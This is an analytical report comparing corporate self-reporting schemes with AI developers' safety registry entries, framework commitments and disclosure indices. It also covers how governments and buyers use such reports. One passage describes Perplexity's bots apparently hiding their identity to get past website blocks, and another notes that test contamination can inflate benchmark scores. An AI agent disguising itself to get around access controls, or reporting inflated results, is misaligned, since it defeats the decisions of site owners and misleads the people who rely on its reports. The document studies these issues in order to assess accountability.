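Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found the same kind of selection among websites. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and it relied heavily on what the sites told it about their own practices. Edelman checked sites with and without the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which used automated tests to find sites that sent spam or spread harmful software. SiteAdvisor rated about 5.4 per cent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5 per cent of other sites.

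Visitors who trusted the seal would therefore have done worse than those who ignored it. The sites may still have followed TRUSTe's rules, because those rules concerned privacy policies and SiteAdvisor tested for other kinds of bad behaviour. But visitors were unlikely to make that distinction. BBBOnLine, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, was harder to obtain, and Edelman did not find the same problem among the sites that had it.

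TRUSTe earned its income from the sites it certified, which gave it a conflict of interest. Researchers have also studied this kind of conflict in experiments on auditors' pay. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised yearly reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The Hiroshima registry closely resembles Responsible Care. Both began with public concern about an industry, both ask mainly about procedures, and both let companies vouch for their own answers. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements, and the OECD does not appear to have delisted anyone. The registry has the advantage that anyone can read its reports, whereas the chemical companies sent their assessments to their own trade body. There is no evidence that the AI developers that file reports are worse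 than those that don't, but the presence of well-known companies is not evidence that they are better, since well-known chemical companies joined Responsible Care too.

### Reports that other records contradicted

In two later cases, researchers came closer to measuring the accuracy of the reports themselves, because they could compare the reports with a second record of the same thing.

The first concerns American nursing homes. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, publishes star ratings for them, based partly on staffing levels. Until April 2018 it relied on unverified staffing figures that homes reported for the two weeks before an inspection, and homes could sometimes guess when inspectors would come. Medicare then switched to daily payroll records, which homes must submit every quarter.

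KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* (2018) compared payroll data with the staffing reported under the old system for more than 14,000 nursing homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll data, and the average fall was 12 per cent. A later academic comparison, *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng and Stevenson, 2019), used a year of payroll data. According to the trade publication McKnight’s, in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, the study covered 15,399 homes and also found that 70 per cent had reported more staff under the old system. The gap was widest among for-profit homes.

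Medicare and the industry objected to the comparison because the two systems cover different periods and count hours differently. Some of the objections have merit. Critics said that the payroll system deducts 30-minute meal breaks and can miss salaried staff's extra hours. But four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour, so salaried staff can't explain much of the gap. Harvard's David Grabowski, who worked on the academic study, considered the comparison fair because Medicare used both sets of figures for the same purpose.

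Many of the homes probably reported their hours truthfully, but their reports could still mislead families. The academic study found that staffing rose markedly around inspections, so a report covering those two weeks could overstate a home's staffing for the other fifty. The two-week average also hid differences between days of the week. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing was about 17 per cent lower at weekends than on weekdays.

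A developer can do something similar on a Hiroshima form by describing the most thorough tests it has run. OpenAI, for instance, gave figures for GPT-4o, a well-tested model, but not for its other models.

Payroll data also come from the homes, so they are still self-reports in a sense, but they are better because homes already keep them to pay staff. A home that invents a nurse also has to invent a payment, which an auditor can look for. Payroll records also include daily figures, which the old form did not collect. From these, Medicare could see that a quarter of homes had reported at least one day without a registered nurse in the last three months of 2017.

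Medicare used this information to lower the ratings of about 1,400 homes over staffing concerns, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. It also announced that a home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would get only one star for staffing. Afterwards, 27 per cent fewer homes reported days without a registered nurse, according to the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG. Seven per cent more homes reported days when a nurse was present for less than the required eight hours, so some homes may have done just enough to avoid the penalty. Overall, the inspector general thought the trends suggested staffing had improved.

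The switch to payroll data replaced the weakest source in the ratings, but only for staffing. Grabowski pointed out that homes still reported most other measures themselves, including how many residents had pressure sores, and that Medicare rarely audited those reports. The better staffing data therefore gave readers no reason to trust the rest of the ratings.

### Honest mistakes in app privacy labels

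Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to describe what data their apps collect before it lists the apps in its App Store. Apple turns the developers' answers into a short "privacy label" on each app's page, but does not routinely verify them before publishing.

Outsiders can check these labels much more easily than nursing home staffing, because anybody can install an app and watch what it sends. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 apps. Developers had declared that about 22 per cent of them collected no data. But of those apps, about 80 per cent contained tracking software, and about 69 per cent contacted a known tracking company when first opened.

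Some of these labels may have been correct under Apple's definition of "collect", which excludes certain data that a company doesn't keep. An app can also contain tracking software without running it. The 69 per cent figure is better evidence, because those apps did contact trackers.

Apps labelled "no data collected" were still less likely to contact a tracking company when first opened than apps whose developers admitted to collecting data, about 92 per cent of which did so. However, a user who believed the label would usually have been wrong. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a registry with a high *f* and a low share of developers who have the practice.

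Dishonesty probably explains only part of this. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in the form. The developers misunderstood Apple's terms, and some did not know what data the ready-made software in their apps collected. The study is too small to measure how common each mistake is, but it shows that developers can get the form wrong without meaning to deceive anyone.

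Organisations that build on someone else's model are likely to make the same kind of mistake in their AI safety reports. A transport operator or a small software firm may report in good faith that its supplier filters dangerous requests, without knowing whether the filter works in its own product. Because the company isn't lying, a larger penalty would help only if it led someone to check whether the filter works.

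### A self-report that researchers still use

The Bhopal accident also led to a better example of self-reporting, the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, which go back to 1987. King and Lenox used the inventory to judge Responsible Care, so they were testing one kind of self-report against another.

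A plant must report if it employs at least ten people and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 25,000 pounds a year for manufacturing or processing. It names each chemical and states how many pounds it released. Under the original law, a plant that failed to report properly could be fined up to $25,000 a day for each violation. The EPA does not measure most of these releases, and it lets companies estimate them from data they already have.

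King and Lenox say the inventory covered more than 95 per cent of the chemical industry's production. It therefore avoids the selection that distorted Responsible Care, because plants can't opt out, however much or little they pollute. It also lets outsiders compare plants with each other and over time, which answers on a Hiroshima form rarely allow.

Companies' reports of their own air emissions are not especially accurate. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with measurements from the EPA's air monitors. For some chemicals, companies reported large falls in emissions, but the measured levels did not fall as much. Monitors also detect pollution from cars and from plants too small to report, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone misreported.

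De Marchi and Hamilton therefore tested the companies' figures against Benford's law. In many large collections of real measurements, this law holds that about 30 per cent of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with a 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid departed from it, but the monitors' readings did not. Both chemicals were heavily regulated, so companies may have had more reason to distort their figures.

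King and Lenox also found simpler errors. Some plants had given the wrong company identification number or dropped its leading zeros, and King and Lenox could match only 3,606 of 4,221 plants to a business database. Mistakes like these hinder research without making a company look cleaner.

The inventory is therefore a favourable case only by comparison. A resident could reasonably use it to learn which nearby plant releases the most of a chemical, but shouldn't rely on a reported fall of a few per cent. Its main advantage is that De Marchi and Hamilton could find its faults, because the companies had published exact quantities and the government had measured some of the same chemicals in the air. Nobody could have tested Responsible Care's self-assessments this way.

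### What separated the better cases from the worse

| Case | Did companies have to report? | What they reported | What outsiders could compare it with | How reliable it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Only members of the trade body | Progress on management practices | Emissions, but not the practices | Membership was no guide to performance |
| TRUSTe seals | No | Privacy practices | Automated tests of related behaviour | Sites with seals were worse on average |
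| Nursing homes before 2018 | Yes | Staff hours over two weeks | Payroll records, but only later | Seven in ten overstated usual staffing |
| Nursing homes with payroll data | Yes | Daily staff hours | Wage payments that auditors can trace | Much better for staffing, though not for other measures |
| App privacy labels | Yes | Types of data collected | The app's own traffic | Most "no data" labels were doubtful |
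| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Pounds of each chemical | Air monitors, for some chemicals | Useful for large differences, weak for small ones |

Making reports compulsory isn't enough to make them reliable, since many of the reports that nursing homes and app developers had to file were misleading. It does stop poor performers from staying out or sheltering in a voluntary scheme. Asking for numbers isn't enough either, because the old nursing home staffing reports were numerical, but each home could influence its staffing during the fortnight they covered.

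The more reliable self-reports combined precise claims with a record that the company could not easily change to match them. For nursing homes this record was the payroll, and for some factories it was air monitor readings. Anyone could likewise inspect an app's traffic, but developers' labels were still poor. Developers seem to have lacked a reason to get the labels right, since a wrong label had consequences only if someone tested the app and Apple acted on the results. Medicare held the payroll records and controlled the star ratings, so a nursing home with no nurse on duty could expect to lose stars.

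The nuclear power industry offers some support for this explanation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants. King and Lenox cite research describing it as highly successful. Unlike the chemical association, the institute was backed by a powerful regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success.

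By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a later piece by one of the study's researchers, says that more effective schemes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and are evaluated clearly and impartially, often by third parties.

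A handful of cases from different industries can't prove which feature matters most. Researchers are also more likely to study a scheme that someone already suspects, so many accurate self-reports may have gone unstudied. Still, the cases fit the theory fairly well, since reports were more reliable where a false one was likely to be noticed and to have consequences for the filer.

Some AI safety reports meet these conditions better than others. Outsiders with access to a released model can test claims about its behavior, such as that it refuses to help make a biological weapon, much as they can check an app's privacy label by watching the app's traffic. Some have compared developers' statements with their own findings. Testing a model is less conclusive than watching an app's traffic, because the model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another.

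Most of the Hiroshima form covers internal company procedures, such as who approves a release and which tests come before it. Readers have nothing to compare these answers with, as was the case with the chemical companies' signed assessments. California's frontier law adds penalties, as the Toxics Release Inventory did, but it sets no common unit like pounds of a chemical, and there is no equivalent of an air monitor to check whether a company ran the safety tests it reports. The closest equivalent to a payroll would be records that a company keeps for its own purposes, such as invoices from outside testers or logs of the computing time its tests used, but neither registry requires a self-assessing company to submit them.

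## Do AI developers' safety statements match what outsiders find?

Researchers have checked AI developers' safety statements in several ways, mostly by comparing them with other public documents. Suppose a company writes in a registry that "we test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release". It could let its readers down in five ways:

- an omission, if the company leaves out that the tests found a serious problem;
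- vagueness, if it writes instead that it tests models "where appropriate", which would be true of almost any conduct;
- an unkept promise, if it later releases a model without testing it;
- an honest error, if its managers believe that staff test every model but staff have missed some;
- a false statement, if the company knows that it doesn't run the tests.

Readers can spot vagueness from the text alone. To find omissions, they need a list of what the company should have covered, and to find broken promises, they need a record of what it did afterwards. Errors and deliberate false statements are much harder to find, because someone usually has to test the model or see evidence from inside the company. Telling the two apart also requires evidence of what the company's staff believed. Most of the research therefore concerns omissions, vagueness and promises.

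### What developers leave out

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documents and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It covered 45 fields for each agent, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in this category (56 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of all 1,350 entries, so developers disclosed much less about safety than about their products in general.

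The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests, but their developers often gave no safety results. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself, rather than the model it runs on.

A blank field doesn't show that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found nothing and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They also counted only information about the agent itself, so a company that relied on its supplier's tests of the underlying model would get no credit for them. This rule is reasonable because an agent's tools and memory create risks that the model alone doesn't have. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23 per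 cent responded, but only four companies offered substantive comments. Some of the others may have had nothing to add, and some may have ignored the email.

The amount of missing information varied widely. The researchers found something for all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but for only one field each for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus. Agents sold to businesses had the most gaps, with nothing found for 66 per cent of safety fields, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. Yet only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The business platforms tended to treat safety as compliance and data security. This matters to customers who use STAR for AI, because a company can hold a genuine security certificate without publishing anything about whether its agent takes harmful actions.

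*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their leading models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much companies have withdrawn. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators, made several of them stricter, and added new companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Six companies from the 2024 index scored lower in 2025, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), though the new indicators could explain part of that too. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing particular facts. AI21, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in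 2024 but not in 2025.

Most companies disclosed that they had evaluated their models for risks. But Wan and colleagues found that the companies often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release.

### Commitments too vague to test

Safety frameworks should be more precise than registry entries, because companies write them to guide decisions about dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria, mostly by adapting risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

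Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice in the group on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
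| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The large gap in governance suggests that most companies could improve quickly, since other companies already make nearly all the commitments they lack. In risk analysis, however, even a company that combined the industry's best practices would score only 28 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for estimating the risks of advanced AI.

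Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment appeared in the framework, not whether it was a good one or whether the company followed it, so these scores don't measure safety. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry measured against standards that others developed over decades.

Their findings on wording are more useful for judging self-reports. Most companies hedged important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that promises to consider a pause if risks become severe can hardly break that promise, because it decides what counts as severe and considering a pause requires no action. Even when the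 wording seems firmer, people can disagree about what it requires, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Companies also gave little sign that anyone would check their decisions. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role similar to that of an executive risk officer.

According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The index's reviewers found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative, so the new versions don't appear to have solved the problem.

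### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed how much public evidence there was that the companies had kept them.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's wording. For example, one commitment became four indicators, including whether a company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two of them independently looked for evidence in documents that the company had published by 31 December 2024. They scored the pair 1 if the evidence was sufficient and 0 if it wasn't. The two agreed on 363 pairs, or about 76 per cent, and settled the rest by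 discussion with their co-authors.

The average company scored about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The results differed more by commitment:

| Commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average |
| Sharing information on risks | About 53% on average; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
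| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | About 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Testing models by attacking them | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk named in the commitment |
| Public reporting | All 16 reported capabilities; all but Apple reported inappropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
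| Helping with society's greatest challenges | No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |

The high score for labelling is misleading because it includes full marks for eight companies to which the commitment did not apply. The other eight, which made models that produce audio or images, averaged 84 per cent.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives the average score for protecting weights as both 17 and 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure fits its other results, because five companies scoring at most 67 per cent can't bring the average of 16 companies above 21 per cent.

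A low score doesn't always mean a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues counted a practice as absent if the company kept it private, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator on weights, so others could probably disclose more without harming their security.

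A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its word either, because the researchers used only the companies' own documents. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when other conduct seemed to work against it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

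The commitment on public reporting provides better evidence, because the companies had promised to publish. OpenAI, the highest scorer, failed two of the commitment's seven indicators because it had not adequately reported its model's limitations or suitable uses. Unless the researchers missed a document or applied too strict a standard, OpenAI did not fully keep that commitment.

The study describes the situation at the end of 2024, and some things have changed since. The companies had said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do some of the public reporting, with penalties that the White House commitments lacked. By 2026 Meta also offered rewards for reporting flaws related to catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

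The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. In some cases a pause now depends on what competitors do. A company that openly changes a policy hasn't lied about it, but customers who chose the company because of the old pledge have still lost what it promised. A registry entry that was accurate when written may also mislead readers if the company has since dropped the policy it describes.

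The clearest cases of unkept promises come from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, whose signatories each agreed to publish a safety framework. Wang and colleagues list Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, among the signatories, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either company by June 2026. Both may have internal policies that serve the same purpose, but unpublished policies would not meet the commitment.

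### How unchecked answers affect a safety grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* uses public documents and also puts questions directly to companies. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave the grades, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

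It also sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that companies rarely make public, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of unreleased models inside the company. Five of the nine answered:

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey | Filed a Hiroshima report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ | Yes | Yes |
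| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of grades and a C+ in its text.)

Nobody checked the answers. The institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. A company might therefore have received a better grade by inventing a good whistleblowing policy.

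The five companies that answered also received the five highest scores, but answering had only a small direct effect on those scores. It was one of ten indicators under information sharing, one of the six areas. It would have counted for a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers had weighted the ten indicators equally, but they chose their own weights, so the exact effect is unknown. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores differed by only 0.01 points.

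The content of the survey answers could matter more. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Reviewers gave companies credit for such policies, so part of Meta's and Google DeepMind's governance grades may depend on private answers that nobody had verified.

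Disclosing more could also expose a company to criticism. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of wide use within the company, and the institute then recommended that it assess risks earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but reviewers couldn't criticise them for something they hadn't disclosed. Hiroshima filers raised a similar worry when they objected to scores.

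Some of the evidence did come from outside the companies. To assess current harms, the institute used safety tests that Stanford University and other groups had run on the models. Reviewers also compared whistleblowing policies with reported events, and concluded that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company. Comparing policies with events is a much better test than reading the policies alone, although some of the events were allegations that the companies may dispute.

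Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the grading framework did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, so it has less control over them after release than companies that run models on their own servers. The three Chinese companies also make open models and received low grades, which is consistent with Mistral's complaint. But the complaint doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, since a company can describe how it tests an open model before releasing it.

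The grades warrant caution for other reasons too. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how widely the reviewers disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, which shows the company's opinion on policy but little about how it tests its models. The institute also says that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The grades of the four companies that ignored the survey probably reflect both poor practices and limited disclosure.

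### Honest errors and false statements

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about how well their own safeguards work. Before the incidents, a manager at either company could have described those safeguards in a registry and sincerely declared the description accurate.

A company can also publish an inflated test score without knowing it. If a model's training data included a test's questions, the model may do well because it has seen the answers, and a company that hasn't measured this overlap may not realize it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

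Companies that build on someone else's model are especially prone to honest errors, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses create agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't foresee every way a business will use its agent, while the business can't inspect how the model behaves.

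None of these five studies was designed to catch deliberate lies. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published, Stelling and colleagues assessed the text of frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute assumed that official reports were true. Wan and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, while Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. A developer that lied carefully could have done well in all five, so the fact that they did not uncover a series of lies is only weak evidence that developers are honest.

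Wang and colleagues rejected some companies' claims to have kept their promises. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting flaws but did not say that these covered its AI systems. Both claims could be sincere, and Meta's depends on how one reads a loosely worded commitment. They show that a company can choose an easy interpretation and claim success without saying anything false.

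The case of Perplexity, an AI search company, comes closer to a factual contradiction. Perplexity publishes the names its bots use to identify themselves to websites. According to Staufer and colleagues, the internet services company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity bots that identified themselves generically to get around blocks. Cloudflare could check Perplexity's account against web traffic. But the published names could all be accurate, in which case Perplexity's failing was an omission. The case also concerned conduct on the web rather than safety testing, where outsiders have no comparable traffic to watch.

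Researchers who work from public documents can't tell what a company's staff believed when they made a statement. A court can order the company to produce internal records that might show this, as could happen in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What the findings mean for registry entries

None of these five studies compared a registry entry with independent evidence. The Future of Life Institute counted whether companies had filed Hiroshima reports, and the Brookings researchers read the reports without testing their claims. It is unclear whether anyone else has tested them, but doing so would be feasible for a few claims, such as those OpenAI made in 2025 about its outside testers.

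Until there are more results of that kind, nobody can reliably estimate the share of registry claims that are false. Existing research gives more reason to expect omissions and vague answers than false claims, since outsiders found both in developers' other safety documents, including those of the best-known companies. An entry that doesn't mention outside testing is therefore poor evidence that the company has none, and a confident but general statement about testing gives little information about what the company did.

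Unlike the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, the AI developers that file Hiroshima reports don't appear to be the weaker performers. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the three that had filed had the three highest grades. This is partly circular because filing was one of the indicators, but the same three also led in risk assessment, where filing wasn't an indicator. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they are better evidence that filers are more open than that filers are safer.

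The transparency index also supports the basic idea of a registry, because companies disclosed new information when asked a standard set of questions. In 2023 the organisers relied on what was already public, but for the 2024 edition they asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Much of it concerned the workers who prepared training data, the computing power used and the rules for users, so it doesn't show that companies will be equally open about the results of safety tests.

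Registries could be particularly useful for tracking promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation or a record of the changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the changes were justified. A dated registry entry that states a promise in full, instead of linking to a web page, would let readers compare that promise with the company's later policy.

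## Do regulators, customers and the public rely on these reports?

A registry entry can reward an honest company or expose a broken promise only if someone reads it and acts on it. Registry operators and filers often describe the readers they hope for, such as customers who choose a supplier by its entry, but these descriptions don't show how people actually use the entries. So far, governments have used Hiroshima reports mainly to inform guidance and policy analysis. There is much less evidence that buyers, insurers or investors base decisions on them.

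### Governments as readers

Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, is the clearest case of a government using the reports. In June 2026 its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for organisations that want to file. Officials studied the reports filed on the first version of the form and picked out common features and best practices. The guide explains each question's purpose, how to approach it and what an answer might include.

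This use hardly depends on whether the reports are true. If one company describes a sensible way to approve a release, another can copy it, even if the first company doesn't follow it in practice. But calling a practice "best" implies that it works, and the reports rarely included results showing that it does. The guide could also make future reports less informative, because reports that follow the same advice will be harder to tell apart.

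Canada has also pointed businesses to the Hiroshima framework, although apparently not as a way to choose a supplier. After hosting the G7 in 2025, its government wrote a toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that adopt AI. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the toolkit lists the framework among its resources for technical expertise, as a practical tool for applying the G7 code. For finding a trustworthy supplier, the toolkit offers lists of pre-screened providers and assessment tools, and it says that choosing suppliers whose products comply with AI standards can reduce risk. The framework appears under a different heading from this advice, even though a small firm looking for an AI supplier is the kind of reader who could gain most from a public registry.

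Policy analysis depends much more on the reports being accurate. The OECD's figures on AI agents, for example, are counts of what filers claim. A minister who reads them as a measure of what companies do may conclude that the industry is managing without new rules. If some of the claims are false, that mistake would affect far more people than one customer's poor choice of supplier would.

### What Japan asks of companies that sell it AI

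A government can also use self-reports as a buyer, when it has a contract to offer. Japan now asks companies that sell it generative AI for a self-report, though not a Hiroshima report. The rules are in the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026; Japanese original *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン*, 2026) and took effect on 1 September 2026. They bind officials, who pass the requirements on to suppliers through tender documents and contracts.

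The guideline includes a checklist of 33 requirements for suppliers. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 20 that apply in principle to every purchase and seven that apply in certain cases, such as when the product handles personal data. The other six are optional and can earn a bidder extra points. (DS-920 is the guideline's catalogue number, and Hamamoto's company sells AI services.)

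The first of the 20 is that the bidder can declare that it understands and follows the common principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries wrote. The Digital Agency gives an example of suitable evidence: the checklist that accompanies those guidelines "or similar". The bidder fills in the checklist itself. Officials decide whether to request evidence, so a ministry could accept the declaration alone.

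This is a documented case of a government accepting a self-report when it buys AI. The 33 requirements do not include filing a Hiroshima report, although the words "or similar" might allow a bidder to submit one in support of its declaration. The Digital Agency's *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* records a suggestion that officials clarify how information on training data relates to international documents such as the Hiroshima framework. If adopted, this might eventually let a supplier reuse its Hiroshima answers.

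Officials don't have to take much else on trust. Suppliers must be able to identify the model they use, including its version, and might submit benchmark results to show that their product is good enough. The guideline tells officials to check a system against their own test scenarios before it goes live, and suggests red-teaming and a mix of internal and external tests. Once the system is in use, officials monitor its output, for example by reading a sample of its logs. The declaration is therefore closer to an entry condition than a reason to choose one bidder over another.

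The Japanese government relies more heavily on a separate list of cloud services that have gone through its security assessment scheme, ISMAP. A ministry buying a cloud service to handle confidential information must in principle choose one from this list, so being listed can bring a provider a good deal of business. Nobody has shown that being in the Hiroshima registry does the same.

Even so, the Digital Agency warns officials that they must still follow the guideline's measures for AI when they choose a listed service. The warning is sensible because a cloud company can register the platform on which it offers AI models without registering the models themselves. The government will then normally treat the data those models handle as meeting its security requirements. A listing is therefore evidence of how the company protects data, but not of whether a model gives false advice.

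### How a buyer uses a self-assessment

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' emails, and four suppliers have each published a self-assessment. The hospital can use these to narrow the field before it arranges any meetings. It might reject a supplier on the self-assessment alone, if the entry covers a different product or admits that the supplier has no procedure for handling incidents. Before accepting a supplier, though, the hospital would need evidence that the supplier's good answers are true.

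The hospital then asks the remaining suppliers for more. Hamamoto argues that private buyers can borrow much of the Japanese checklist, and the first four requests below have counterparts in the guideline:

| What the hospital wants to know | What a self-assessment might contain | What the hospital could ask for as well |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the assistant use? | The name of the model | The exact version, and new tests after any major update |
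| Does it invent medical facts? | "We test for accuracy" | The test results, and a trial on the hospital's own sample emails |
| What happens to patients' data? | A summary of the privacy policy | Contract terms on its use, including whether the supplier may train models on it |
| What happens if something goes wrong? | A description of the incident team | A duty in the contract to hand over data and cooperate with an audit |
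| Has any outsider checked these answers? | The name of a certificate | The audit report, and a list of the products and controls it covers |

The trial is especially useful because the supplier doesn't choose the emails. It could show that the assistant makes up a drug name, which no questionnaire would reveal. But it can't show how the supplier stores data or approves updates. For those, the hospital needs documents, and a contract that gives it a remedy if the documents are wrong.

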